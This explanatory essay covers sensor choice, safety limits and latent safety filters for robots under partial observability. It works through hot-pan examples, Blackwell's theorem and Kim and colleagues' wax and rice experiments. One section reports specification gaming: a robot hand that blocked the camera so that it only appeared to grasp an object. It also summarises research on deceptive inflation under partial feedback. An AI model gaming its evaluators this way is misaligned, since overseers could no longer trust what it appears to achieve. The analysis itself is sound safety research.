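$$\min\Big(1,\frac{\xi}{q}\Big)\ \text{with RGB only}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-q+\min(q,\xi)\ \text{with a perfect sensor}$$

When $q$ is below 0.05, both robots can grasp every pan within the limit, and the sensor adds nothing to the reward. When nearly all pans are hot, even the robot with the perfect sensor has to leave most of them alone. The difference in reward is largest at $q=\sqrt{\xi}$, or about 0.22, so the example is close to the worst case.

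### Average, belief and hard limits

The RGB robot satisfies the limit of 0.05, but one in five of its grasps still ends in a burn, and that is the risk to a person next to it when it reaches for a pan. A robot that grasped every pan would have the same burn rate per grasp. The limit applies to burns per pan encountered, including pans the robot leaves alone, so a robot can meet it by grasping fewer pans without making each grasp any safer.

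Whether it is acceptable to control only an average depends on what the limit is supposed to protect. An average is probably the right thing to control if a burn means a scorched gripper pad that costs a few dollars, but it clearly isn't if the robot hands the pan to a child.

Designers have several alternatives, and they differ a great deal when the state is hidden. A *belief limit* caps the probability of harm given what the robot has observed so far. With a belief limit of 5 percent, the robot may grasp only if the pan is hot with a probability of at most 0.05 given its observations. A *hard limit*, like a failure set, rules out the harm altogether. Isom and colleagues use yet another version, in which the average cost has to stay under the limit for every possible initial state. For the pan this means that even when the pan is hot, the robot may grasp it at most 5 percent of the time.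 The best expected rewards are then:

| Limit | RGB only | Imperfect thermal sensor | Perfect thermal sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pans: expected cost at most 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| For each initial state: expected cost at most 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Belief limit: risk of at most 5 percent at each grasp | 0 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hard limit: no hot pan ever | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

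The imperfect sensor does well under the belief limit because only 2 of the 78 pans that read "cold" are hot, a risk of 2.6 percent. With a belief limit of 2 percent, its reward would drop to 0. Under a hard limit, it is as useless as the RGB camera because the risk isn't zero. More generally, if every observation leaves some probability of danger, a hard limit permits only doing nothing, and in some tasks even that is dangerous. A designer who sets a hard limit therefore usually relies on an assumption, for instance that the sensor's error never exceeds 5 °C.

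A limit stated as a probability can belong to either group. "The robot may burn something in at most 5 percent of runs" is an average over runs, and in the pan example it is the same as the cost limit. Unlike a belief limit, which applies after every history that can occur, it does not restrict the risk on a particular occasion.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which an action meets a safety limit on average but exceeds it after a particular observation. A robot can take a cup out of a storage space with its left or right hand. Each hand hits the storage with probability 0.1, and the left succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.85. If the average probability of hitting the storage must stay below 0.2, both hands are allowed and the left is better. But the robot also gets an imperfect signal of whether it is holding the cup. If it uses the left hand and the signal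 is negative, the probability that it has hit the storage is 0.28. Wang and colleagues require this probability to stay below 0.2, and the probability of success to exceed 0.8, whatever the robot observes, so only the right hand is allowed.

They recommend this stricter rule for fields such as driving and disaster rescue, where the damage can be irreversible. But in the robot example, the rule penalizes finding out about danger as well as danger itself. If the robot received no signal after using its left hand, its belief in a collision would stay at 0.1, and the left hand would be allowed. With a perfect collision sensor, the belief would jump to 1 in a tenth of all runs, and neither hand would be allowed, even though the number of collisions is the same. A limit on the belief *before* each action seems better, since a robot cannot prevent a collision by learning of it afterwards.

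### Can more information hurt?

In each row of the table above, the reward goes up or stays the same from left to right. For the average limit and the hard limit, a classic theorem guarantees this.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as anything whose outcome has a known probability in each state, so a sensor reading qualifies. Each rule for acting on the outcome has an expected loss in each state. One experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any combination of expected losses across the states that is attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

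For the pan, the list is the pair $(g_{\text{hot}},g_{\text{cold}})$, the probabilities of grasping a hot pan and a cold one. With the RGB camera, the robot can attain only pairs with $g_{\text{hot}}=g_{\text{cold}}$. With the imperfect sensor, it can also attain $(0.1,\,0.95)$ by grasping on "cold", $(0.9,\,0.05)$ by grasping on "hot", and everything in between by mixing. With the perfect sensor, it can attain any pair. The pair determines both the expected reward, $0.2\,g_{\text{hot}}+0.8\,g_{\text{cold}}$, and the expected cost, $0.2\,g_{\text{hot}}$, so adding attainable pairs cannot lower the best reward within a given cost limit. A hard limit is the special case where the cost limit is zero.

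Blackwell's theorem connects this to a simpler test. Write each sensor as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each reading. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives the modern statement: sensor $P$ is more informative than sensor $Q$ exactly when

$$Q=PM$$

for some matrix $M$ of probabilities. $M$ describes a *garbling*, a random corruption of the readings that does not depend on the state. One direction is easy to see. A robot with the better sensor can corrupt its own readings according to $M$ and then act just as the other robot would, so it can do at least as well. The other direction is harder. Blackwell proved it in 1951 only for problems with two states, like the pan. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removes that restriction.

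The imperfect thermal sensor is a garbling of the perfect one, because one could reproduce it by flipping 10 percent of the perfect sensor's hot readings and 5 percent of its cold ones. The RGB camera is an extreme garbling of both, with every reading replaced by the same uninformative image. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that every Bayesian decision maker can expect to do at least as well with the more informative signal. The same holds for tasks with many steps. If a designer adds a sensor and nothing else changes, the robot can ignore the new readings, so every old policy is still available.

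Many pairs of sensors are not comparable in this way. Take a second thermal sensor that detects 99 percent of hot pans but gives a false alarm for 30 percent of cold ones. Neither it nor the 90 percent sensor is a garbling of the other. At a cost limit of 0.05, the 90 percent sensor is better, with a reward of 0.82 against 0.67. At a limit of 0.002, the 99 percent sensor is better, with a reward of about 0.56 against 0.08. So which of two sensors is safer may depend on how much harm is tolerable. For the same reason, the theorem supports adding a thermal camera to an RGB camera but not necessarily replacing one with the other.

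Belief limits fall outside the theorem. Suppose 4 percent of pans are hot and the belief limit is 5 percent. A robot with only an RGB camera is allowed to grasp every pan, for a reward of 1. If it gets a perfect thermal sensor, it has to refuse the hot ones, and its reward drops to 0.96. The robot cannot ignore the sensor, because the limit applies to everything it has observed. The sensor prevents all the burns, but someone who compared only the rewards of two robots that both meet the safety limit would conclude that it had made things worse.

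The theorem also does not cover a robot that has to learn from limited data. Blackwell's decision maker knows the probability of every reading in every state, whereas a learner has to estimate these probabilities, and additional readings give it more to estimate.

Suppose a robot has practiced on twenty pans with a useless extra sensor that displays a random digit from 0 to 9, and each digit has appeared with two of the pans. For any given digit, the probability that both pans were cold is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If the robot treats a digit as safe when it has never appeared with a hot pan, and grasps whenever it sees a safe digit, it will grasp about 64 percent of new pans. A fifth of those are hot, so its expected cost is about 0.13, far over the limit of 0.05.

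Without the digits, the robot could use all twenty pans to make a single estimate of how many are hot, then grasp just often enough to use up the budget if the estimate were right. Averaged over all the practice sets it might have had, its expected cost would be about 0.065, which is also over the limit, but by much less.

A Bayesian with the right model would ignore the digits because they mean nothing, but the learner can find this out only by handling more pans. In a task with many steps the problem can become much worse, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every new observation. Zaccaria and colleagues note that learning a nearly optimal policy for an unknown POMDP takes exponentially many samples in the worst case, and they propose a learning algorithm that uses only a window of recent observations and actions.

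## What does an agent learn when its camera misses the danger?

The calculations for the pan assumed a robot that makes the best possible use of its observations. A robot that has to learn its behavior can do much worse. Kim and colleagues studied this in three experiments, with a simulated vehicle that must not overheat, a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the same kind of arm pouring rice from an opaque bottle. They published the first two in October 2025. A later revision added the rice and changed the study's title to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

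Each experiment compared a world model that received only RGB images with one that also received data from a sensor suited to the danger, either a thermal camera for heat or a touch sensor for the bottle. The two heating tasks used Dreamer, an existing type of world model whose latent state also reflects earlier images, so the RGB-only models in those tasks did not depend on the current image alone.

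### A vehicle on a hot plate

The simulated vehicle follows the unicycle model, a standard simplification of a wheeled robot that moves in the direction it faces and can turn. Its state consists of its position, heading and heat. Part of the floor is a hot plate, and each step the vehicle spends there raises its heat by 0.0015 (as printed). The vehicle fails if its heat exceeds a limit.

Two simulated cameras record the scene. The infrared image shows heat as it builds up. The RGB image shows where the vehicle and the plate are, but it shows signs of burning only after the vehicle has left the plate. Until then, a cool vehicle and an overheated one look the same in RGB. The team designed the task this way so that RGB images would not be enough to tell safe from unsafe.

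With infrared input, the learned fallback policy drove off the plate before the vehicle overheated, but with RGB images alone it stayed there. According to Kim and colleagues' project page, the RGB-only filter kept failure out of view without preventing it.

To see how training can lead to this, suppose that in every recording the vehicle stays on the plate for ten steps and overheats after the sixth. The ten images look alike, but six are labeled "safe" and four "failure". A classifier can do no better than give all ten a failure probability of 40 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent, their margin is +0.1, which counts as safe. Once the vehicle leaves the plate, the burn is visible and the label is always "failure", so the margin is −0.5. Staying therefore has a higher safety value than leaving, and the fallback policy stays, even if the vehicle has only just arrived and could still leave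 unharmed.

Adding some early departures to the recordings may not change this. Suppose half of the vehicles leave after three steps, before they overheat, and the other half stay for ten. Leaving then leads to a visible burn only half the time and has an average margin of 0. But only 4 of every 13 images on the plate have the failure label, so staying has a higher margin, about +0.19. If the other half stay for a hundred steps instead, 94 of every 103 images on the plate have the failure label, and the fallback policy leaves. The plate is equally hot in all these cases, but the policy's choice depends on how often an uninformative image has the failure label in the recordings.

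The behavior doesn't require any intent to deceive, though it may look like a cover-up. Training favors actions with a high predicted margin, and the margin depends on what the predicted images look like.

A policy could still move the vehicle off the plate using only the camera. The RGB image shows the plate, so the policy could follow a simple rule such as "never spend more than three steps on the plate". The vehicle would sometimes leave earlier than necessary, but the policy would not need to measure the heat.

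*When World Models Lie* describes a filter that can detect the system's own mistakes in some cases. It compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the next image, and it becomes more cautious when the two differ. The test used a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground. On a slippery patch, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast, each new image showed it farther along than predicted. The difference grew, and the paper reports that the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time. The same check probably wouldn't help the vehicle on the hot plate, because the RGB images there look just as the model predicted even when it is wrong about the heat.

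### Wax over a hot plate

The wax task uses a Franka Research 3 arm and has a temperature limit of 72 °C. The filter can prevent overheating by lifting the pan. Kim and colleagues allowed the arm to move only up and down, so the fallback policy had very few options.

An operator steered the arm by remote control in 180 recordings, which included both safe and unsafe behavior. The team used 140 for training and kept 40 for evaluation. Because wax heats slowly, the models used only three images per second. The value function and the fallback policy then learned from simulated futures of up to 16 steps, or about five seconds.

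In the tests, the filter took over when the safety value fell to 0.3. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the RGB-only filter lifted it in 3 of 20, or 15 percent. With only 20 trials per filter, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 80 to 100 percent for the filter with both cameras and 4 to 39 percent for the RGB-only filter. They are still far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

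The RGB-only filter took over, on average, at a thermal brightness corresponding to about 69 °C, three degrees below the limit, so its failure was not due to slow reactions. Its timing was erratic, with a spread of about 6 °C, and some interventions may well have come too late, but Kim and colleagues describe it as conservative overall. The filter with both cameras consistently took over just below the limit.

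The RGB-only filter chose poor actions after taking over. To find out why, the team gave both world models the first few frames of a recording in which the arm lifts the pan, along with the arm's later actions, and had them predict the rest. Both correctly predicted images of a rising pan. The model with thermal input also predicted that the wax would stay safe, whereas the RGB-only model predicted a violation.

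This error can explain both the early interventions and the missing lifts. Before each action, the filter checks whether failure will still be avoidable afterwards. In the model with both cameras, holding the pan a little longer is acceptable as long as lifting it will still work. The safety value stays high until the wax is close to the limit, and then the fallback policy lifts the pan. But if a model predicts that lifting also leads to failure, no action looks safe, so the safety value drops early and the filter takes over. Since the model predicts failure whether the fallback policy holds or lifts the pan, its predictions don't clearly favor lifting.

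A model can detect that an intervention is needed without predicting which intervention will work. Raising the filter's threshold would not have helped, because the same fallback policy would only have taken over sooner.

It is less clear why the RGB-only model made this error. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the model not learning well how actions affect the quantities that determine safety. Another possible explanation is that some pans in the recordings were lifted off the plate too late and were still above the limit while in the air. In RGB images, they look much like pans lifted in time, so similar images would have contradictory labels. Nobody has tested this explanation.

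The lift rate also isn't quite the same as the rate of prevented accidents, because the team ended a trial either when the robot had lifted the pan safely or when the model's own failure classifier reported a violation. With RGB images alone, more than half of the violations the classifier reported on the held-out recordings were false alarms. Some of the 17 trials without a lift may therefore have ended while the wax was still below 72 °C.

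Because training was somewhat unstable, the team saved 15 versions of each filter during training and reported the best one. This probably makes all the filters look better than they would after a typical training run. It does not explain the RGB-only filter's poor result, since that result also came from the filter's best version.

### Why correct labels were not enough

The RGB-only model had the same thermal labels as the model with both cameras. After teaching the world model to reconstruct and predict images, the team continued training it with the labels, adjusting the whole model, including the encoder, and not just a classifier on top of it. If correct labels could make up for a missing sensor, the two filters should have performed about equally well.

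But labels can only help a model use differences that its input contains, such as visibly melted wax. Where hot and cold wax looked the same, the model could learn from the labels only how often such an image came with a failure.

The missing sensor explains only part of what went wrong. It limits how well a robot can judge when to lift the pan, but the robot can still learn that lifting helps, because lifting moves any pan away from the heat, whatever its temperature. A third filter, whose world model had learned to predict thermal images, lifted the pan in every trial with only an RGB camera on the robot. An RGB camera therefore allows a higher lift rate than the 15 percent that this training procedure achieved with 140 recordings and a single safe-or-unsafe label per frame.

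### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the third experiment, the arm pours rice from an opaque bottle and must not spill any. This time the camera can see a spill, but it cannot see how much rice is in the bottle, and a movement that is harmless with a nearly empty bottle may cause a spill with a full one. The touch sensor in the gripper provides evidence about the contents, because a heavier bottle deforms the sensor's gel pad differently.

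Kim and colleagues collected 650 recordings and tested the models' predictions on 50 action sequences that had led to a spill. The RGB-only model predicted a failure probability below 0.2 for more than half of these sequences, while the model with touch did so for only one.

In the wax task, most of the RGB-only model's errors were false alarms, but here it missed real dangers. Missing information can cause either kind of error. Suppose the arm is about to tilt a bottle, and one in eight bottles that look the same on camera is full enough to spill at that angle. Without further evidence, the best estimate of the chance of a spill is 12.5 percent for each of these bottles. That is correct on average but far too low for the full ones.

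Even a well-trained model can therefore give a low prediction before a spill. If the RGB-only model's probabilities were accurate on average, fewer than a fifth of the sequences it rated below 0.2 would end in a spill. A group with 26 spills would then contain more than 130 sequences, most of them harmless. A designer who checked only average accuracy might be satisfied with such a model, even though it missed most of the spills.

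The consequences depend on the filter's threshold. A filter that intervened only at a predicted probability of 0.2 or more would have let more than half of these 50 sequences through. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also stop more harmless pours. Calibration lets a designer choose this threshold systematically, but the camera still can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

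Fifty spills are enough to show a large difference between the two models, but too few to measure the touch model's error rate precisely. It missed one of the 50, or 2 percent, and its true rate could easily be several times higher. The test also covered only predictions for recorded movements. A robot that acts on such predictions will encounter different situations, because its filter changes what happens next.

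### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an *estimation gap*. The observations do not show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. The problem with the rice is a *prediction gap*, in which a violation is visible once it happens but the robot cannot reliably foresee it. In the notation for histories and failure sets, the two gaps concern different probabilities:

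$$\underbrace{\Pr(s_t\in\mathcal{F}\mid h_t)}_{\text{estimation}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\Pr(s_{t+k}\in\mathcal{F}\mid h_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1})}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The left-hand expression is the probability that the system is in the failure set at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed and done. An estimation gap exists when this probability is often far from both 0 and 1. The right-hand expression is the probability of being in the failure set $k$ steps later if the robot takes certain actions. In a pure prediction gap, the left-hand probability is close to 0 or 1 at every moment, but the right-hand probability is not.

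While the vehicle is on the hot plate, the RGB image does not show whether it has overheated. The image shows this only after the vehicle leaves the plate, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

An estimation gap usually brings a prediction gap with it, since it is hard to predict how hot the wax will be in five seconds without knowing how hot it is now. A prediction gap can also occur alone, as it did in the rice task, where the camera shows every spill but the RGB-only model failed to predict most of the spills in the test. Latent safety filters rely on the assumption that an observation reveals whether the system is in the failure set. This assumption rules out an estimation gap, but the rice task satisfies it and still has a prediction gap.

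A filter can still be useful despite a prediction gap. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the bag of Skittles prevented many spills, although its camera could not see into the bag either. The gap does more harm when the outcome varies more among situations that look alike.

Some surprises are not due to a missing sensor. If a single grain bounces off the rim of a bowl, there may be no practical way to predict it. With the bottle, however, adding touch reduced the number of badly underestimated spills from more than 25 to one, so most of the uncertainty must have come from something a sensor could detect.

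A prediction gap is also easier for a designer to discover than an estimation gap. When a robot with a prediction gap spills rice, the rice is on the table at the end of the recording, so someone who watches the video can label the spill and notice that the model failed to predict it. With an estimation gap, the video of an accident can look exactly like the video of a success. A company that equipped its robots only with RGB cameras could collect thousands of hours of apparently faultless operation while pans were overheating. To find out, it would need a thermometer or a thermal camera for at least some of the recordings, or complaints from customers.

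These experiments can't establish how common such gaps are outside the laboratory. They all come from one research group, two of whose members had helped develop the latent safety filter. The group chose controlled tasks in which it could determine how much the camera reveals, and Kim and colleagues note that such failures are harder to characterize in more complex environments. An ordinary kitchen may provide clues that these tasks lacked, such as steam, a lit burner or the sound of sizzling, but it also has many more dangers, and designers will not have thought of them all.

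The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues provides some independent support, but it took place entirely in simulation, and the danger was visible in the image. Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the wax or rice experiment.

### When the evaluator has the limited view

In the wax experiment, the labels were reliable but the robot's input was not. The reverse can also happen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for training an agent without a hand-written reward function. From time to time, a person watches two short video clips of the agent's behavior and chooses the better one. An algorithm finds a reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns to maximize it through reinforcement learning.

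One of the agents was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators judged the clips from a single camera angle and could not easily tell how far apart the hand and the object were, so they rewarded the failure as a success. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. DeepMind (2020) later cited the case as an example of how inaccurate human feedback can lead to *specification gaming*, in which an agent satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result.

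The robot hand and the vehicle on the hot plate ended up behaving similarly, and each policy scored well because of what a camera failed to show. The hand's training signal was wrong, and giving the evaluators better visual cues corrected it. That remedy would not have helped the vehicle, because its training labels were already right. It needed better input, or a training procedure that made better use of the input it had.

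*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who observes only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behavior that seems better given that belief. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback always leads to *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better than it is, as the robot hand did. In overjustification, the agent goes out of its way to make a good impression, like a robot that keeps holding a clean pan up to the camera when it could be washing the next one.

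Lang and colleagues show that knowing exactly what the evaluator can observe is sometimes enough to determine the intended objective from the feedback, apart from a constant that does not affect the choice of behavior. In other realistic cases, several objectives would explain the same feedback, and collecting more feedback of the same kind cannot reveal which one the person meant.

A robot can have both problems at once. Suppose the team had labeled the wax from the RGB video instead of using a thermal camera. They would have labeled many overheated pans "safe", and the robot would have learned to leave the pan on the plate until the wax visibly melted. The test recordings would have had the same kind of labels, so the filter could have scored very well while regularly letting the wax exceed 72 °C.

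## How can a sensor be tested for what it reveals?

A team that suspects that its camera misses a danger can test the camera before building a safety filter around it. The team needs camera recordings and a safety label for each recorded moment from a more reliable instrument. It can then measure how well the images predict the labels. Measuring this by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can make a useful sensor look worthless.

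### Accuracy and information

Suppose again that one pan in five is hot. Someone who always guesses "cold" is right 80 percent of the time. Following the imperfect thermal sensor's reading instead, which detects 90 percent of hot pans and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of cold ones, raises that to 94 percent.

The sensor that detects 99 percent of hot pans also gives a false alarm for 30 percent of cold ones. These false alarms outnumber the correct detections, so a pan is more likely to be cold even when the sensor reads "hot". The most accurate guess is therefore always "cold", which is right 80 percent of the time, the same as with no sensor. The readings are still valuable, because only about one in 280 pans with a "cold" reading is hot.

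*Mutual information* gives such a sensor credit. It is the amount by which an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$, on average:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the *entropy* of the label, its uncertainty before the observation, measured in bits. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing $I(Y;X)$ by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, when the observation gives no information about the label, to 1, when it always determines the label.

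For the pans, $H(Y)$ is 0.72 bits. The imperfect sensor reads "hot" for 22 pans in 100, of which 18 are hot, leaving 0.68 bits of uncertainty. It reads "cold" for the other 78, of which 2 are hot, leaving 0.17 bits. The weighted average is 0.28 bits, so the sensor removes 0.44 of the 0.72 bits, for a score of about 0.61.

| Sensor | Accuracy of the best guess | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|
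| None (always guess "cold") | 0.80 | 0 |
| Detects 99 percent, 30 percent false alarms | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Detects 90 percent, 5 percent false alarms | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 |

The score still isn't enough to decide which sensor to buy. When the cost limit was 0.002, the sensor that scores 0.37 allowed a much higher reward than the one that scores 0.61, because missing very few hot pans matters most under such a strict limit.

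A sensor with a high average score can also miss a rare danger. A thermal sensor might be perfect except that it reads "cold" for polished steel. If one hot pan in twenty is polished, the sensor scores 0.89 but misses every hot polished pan. A designer should therefore compute the score separately for each kind of object that the sensor might read differently.

### Testing a real camera

For the pan sensor, four probabilities are enough to calculate the information. Camera images have too many possible values for this, and no two are exactly alike. Kim and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound with the help of a classifier:

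$$I(Y;X)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\big]$$

$Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The average on the right, called the *cross-entropy*, equals $H(Y\mid X)$ if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and is larger if they are wrong. A poor classifier therefore makes the information look smaller than it is. The estimate can be too large only through chance errors in a small test set.

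Even an accurate classifier gives a poor bound if its probabilities are unrealistic. Suppose a classifier follows the imperfect pan sensor and always assigns a probability of 99.9 percent to its answer. It is right for 94 percent of pans, but its bound on the normalized information is only 0.17. If it assigns 99.99 percent instead, the bound falls below zero. Kim and colleagues correct for overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on separate data, to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. In the pan example, this would raise the bound to 0.55, still a little below the true 0.61 because one number cannot perfectly correct the probabilities for both sensor readings.

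For the classifier they used a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of an encoder's outputs and converts it into a probability. They froze the image encoders of their trained world models, so that the probe could use only what the encoders already extracted. The normalized scores for the three tasks were:

| Task | RGB camera | Sensor suited to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle | 0.182 | 0.909 (thermal) |
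| Wax | 0.221 | 0.801 (thermal) |
| Rice | 0.962 | 0.221 (touch) |

In both heating tasks, the RGB image removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about the label. The difference between the RGB and thermal cameras looked much smaller when measured by accuracy, which for the vehicle was 0.864 with RGB and 0.982 with thermal.

The thermal scores provide a check on the method, because the right answer is known. The wax labels came from the thermal image itself, so that image determines the label completely and the true score is 1. The probe found 0.801. In the simulation, the thermal image also contains everything needed to determine the label, and the probe found 0.909. Adding the RGB image even lowered this slightly, to 0.903, which is impossible for the true information, since nobody knows less after receiving a second image. (For the wax, both cameras together scored 0.853.)

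So the method can miss a fifth of the information in an easy case, and it may miss more in an RGB image, where signs of heat such as a patch of melted wax are subtler. The score also depends on the encoder. For the same RGB camera, the wax score was 0.221 with the encoder from the world model that received both kinds of images, and 0.15 with the encoder from the model that received RGB but learned to reproduce both. A difference of this size is therefore weak evidence about the camera.

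A low score is therefore a reason to investigate further before buying a new sensor. The encoder may have discarded information that was in the image, as in Mootz and colleagues' maze, so a team could first train a larger network directly on the images and labels. If several serious attempts fail, the sensor probably doesn't capture the information, although this kind of test cannot prove that.

The wax scores also rest on very little data. For the simulated vehicle, Kim and colleagues generated 4,000 new drives and used 3,200 to train the probe, 400 to calibrate it and 400 to evaluate it. For the wax, they had only 40 held-out recordings, which they split into 32, 4 and 4. Each recording contains many images, but images of the same pan taken a third of a second apart are nearly identical. With four recordings for evaluation, one unusual lift could shift the result noticeably. The choice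 of split probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.221 and 0.801, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.801 and 0.853. Rotating the recordings through the three roles would have let the team evaluate the probe on all 40.

The probe also looks at one image at a time, so it gives no credit for what a robot could remember from earlier images.

These tests require labels from another instrument, because an RGB camera would score very well against labels based on its own video. The other instrument doesn't have to be on every robot. A borrowed thermal camera and a few dozen recordings would be enough for a first estimate.

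### Looking sixteen steps ahead

For the rice, adding touch cut the number of badly underestimated spills from more than 25 to one. But a designer choosing between the scores of 0.962 and 0.221 would keep the camera and remove the touch sensor, which seems to be the wrong choice.

The calculation is correct, but it concerns whether rice has spilled by now, which an RGB image shows almost perfectly. To detect a prediction gap, a designer needs a different quantity:

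$$I(Y_{t+k};\,X_t\mid a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1})$$

the information that the present observation gives about the label $k$ steps later, when the actions in between are known. If one in eight bottles that look alike would spill, as in the earlier example, the uncertainty about the later label is 0.54 bits, and the image removes none of it. The same camera can therefore score nearly 1 for the present label and 0 for the future one.

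Kim and colleagues examine the future with a second test, which involves the whole world model. They give it five steps of recorded images and actions, followed by the actions for another 16 steps without any images. The failure classifier then labels the predicted latent states, and the team compares these labels with what really happened. Out of every 1,000 predictions on the held-out wax recordings, the results were roughly:

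| | RGB only | RGB and thermal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and predicted safe | 751 | 894 |
| Safe, but predicted unsafe | 148 | 4 |
| Unsafe, and predicted unsafe | 83 | 81 |
| Unsafe, but predicted safe | 19 | 20 |
| F1 score | 0.899 | 0.986 |

The *F1 score* is a common summary of such a table. Kim and colleagues treat "safe" as the category to be detected, so their score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct "safe" predictions}}{2\times\text{correct "safe" predictions}+\text{all errors}}$$

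They describe the RGB-only model as relatively accurate on this basis, but the score is misleadingly high because about 90 percent of the cases were safe. A model that always predicted "safe" would score 0.946, higher than the RGB-only model. Treating "unsafe" as the category to be detected seems more suitable for a test of safety. The scores are then about 0.50 for the RGB-only model, 0.87 for the model with both cameras, and 0 for the one that always predicts "safe".

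The RGB-only model probably does worse than a constant guess because of how the team trained its classifier. The training procedure averages the errors on safe and unsafe images separately and weights the two averages equally. With nine safe images for every unsafe one, a missed violation counts nine times as much as a false alarm, so predicting "unsafe" for an ambiguous image gives a lower expected loss.

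The table also contains a less comfortable result for the thermal camera. Both models missed about a fifth of the violations. In this test, the whole benefit of thermal input was that it nearly eliminated false alarms. (The simulated vehicle showed a similar pattern, with F1 scores of 0.927 and 0.967 and the same share of missed violations for both models.)

A label has only two values, so when the two models disagree, one of them must be right. The RGB-only model was wrong in 16.7 percent of all cases and the model with both cameras in 2.4 percent. Even if they were never wrong on the same case, the model with both cameras was right in at least 87 percent of their disagreements. More than three quarters of the disagreements were false alarms by the RGB-only model.

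An average over all recorded movements can still hide failures in the decision that matters. The filter must choose between holding the pan and lifting it, and the RGB-only filter failed at this in 17 of 20 trials. A better test of this choice would have the model predict the outcomes of both actions from the same moment and check whether it identifies the safer one. But a recording contains only one of the two outcomes, so the team would have to collect pairs of similar situations in which the operator did different things, or repeat the experiment with the real pan.

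The rollout test also cannot show which part of the system caused an error. The camera may have missed the heat, the encoder may have dropped it, or the model may have learned the wrong effect of lifting. Running the probe as well makes sense because it tests only the images and the encoder.

### Limits on every controller

A good probe score shows that a sensor provides at least a certain amount of information. Proving that a sensor is not good enough requires an upper bound on how well any controller can perform with it, regardless of network size or training time. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives such a bound from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing a signal from a noisy transmission.

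Start with a single decision, and scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the best expected reward without any sensor, and let $I(o;s)$ be the mutual information between the observation and the state. No controller can have an expected reward above the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ I(o;s)$$

The left-hand side is zero at $p=q$ and grows as $p$ rises above $q$. With a useless sensor, $I(o;s)=0$, so $p$ cannot exceed $q$ and the robot does no better than it would without the sensor. The upper limit on $p$ rises as $I(o;s)$ increases.

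Suppose half of all pans are hot, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for grasping a cold pan or leaving a hot one alone. Without a sensor, $q=0.5$. The 90 percent sensor provides 0.62 bits, which gives a ceiling of 0.926, and the best controller comes very close, at 0.925. If only a fifth of pans are hot, $q$ is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1, but the best controller achieves only 0.94. The ceiling is 1 because the formula requires only 0.32 bits to go from 0.8 to a perfect score, and the sensor provides 0.44. But the formula considers only the total amount of information, and this sensor's information is not in the form the robot would need to avoid every error.

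This problem is worse with an ordinary camera, because an RGB image contains a lot of information about the pan's position and color. If the state includes position and color, all of that information counts toward $I(o;s)$, and the ceiling will be useless even if the image contains nothing about heat. For a single decision that depends only on temperature, the designer can avoid the problem by counting only the information about temperature.

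For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues start by calculating a ceiling for the last step. They add it to the best reward available one step earlier, apply the same formula again, and continue back to the first step. Their first example is a robot in a row of five cells, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the four cells without lava, and it can move left or right. The task lasts five steps, and the reward for each step is 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

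In this example, a robot with no sensor can do quite well. If it moves left, then right, then right again, it reaches the goal from every starting cell, because a robot in the leftmost cell stays there if it tries to move left, and a robot that reaches the goal stays there too. This plan has an expected reward of 3.425, compared with 4.1 for a robot that always knows its position. For a sensor that reports a random cell, the method gives an upper bound of 3.5, slightly above the reward of the plan that uses no sensor. The calculation took about 0.2 seconds, while an exact solution took 20 seconds.

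So an agent can earn five sixths of the best possible reward even when its sensor provides no information. Similarly, the vehicle could have stayed safe by never spending more than three steps on the hot plate. A designer who finds that a sensor misses a danger should first check whether a fixed routine would be good enough.

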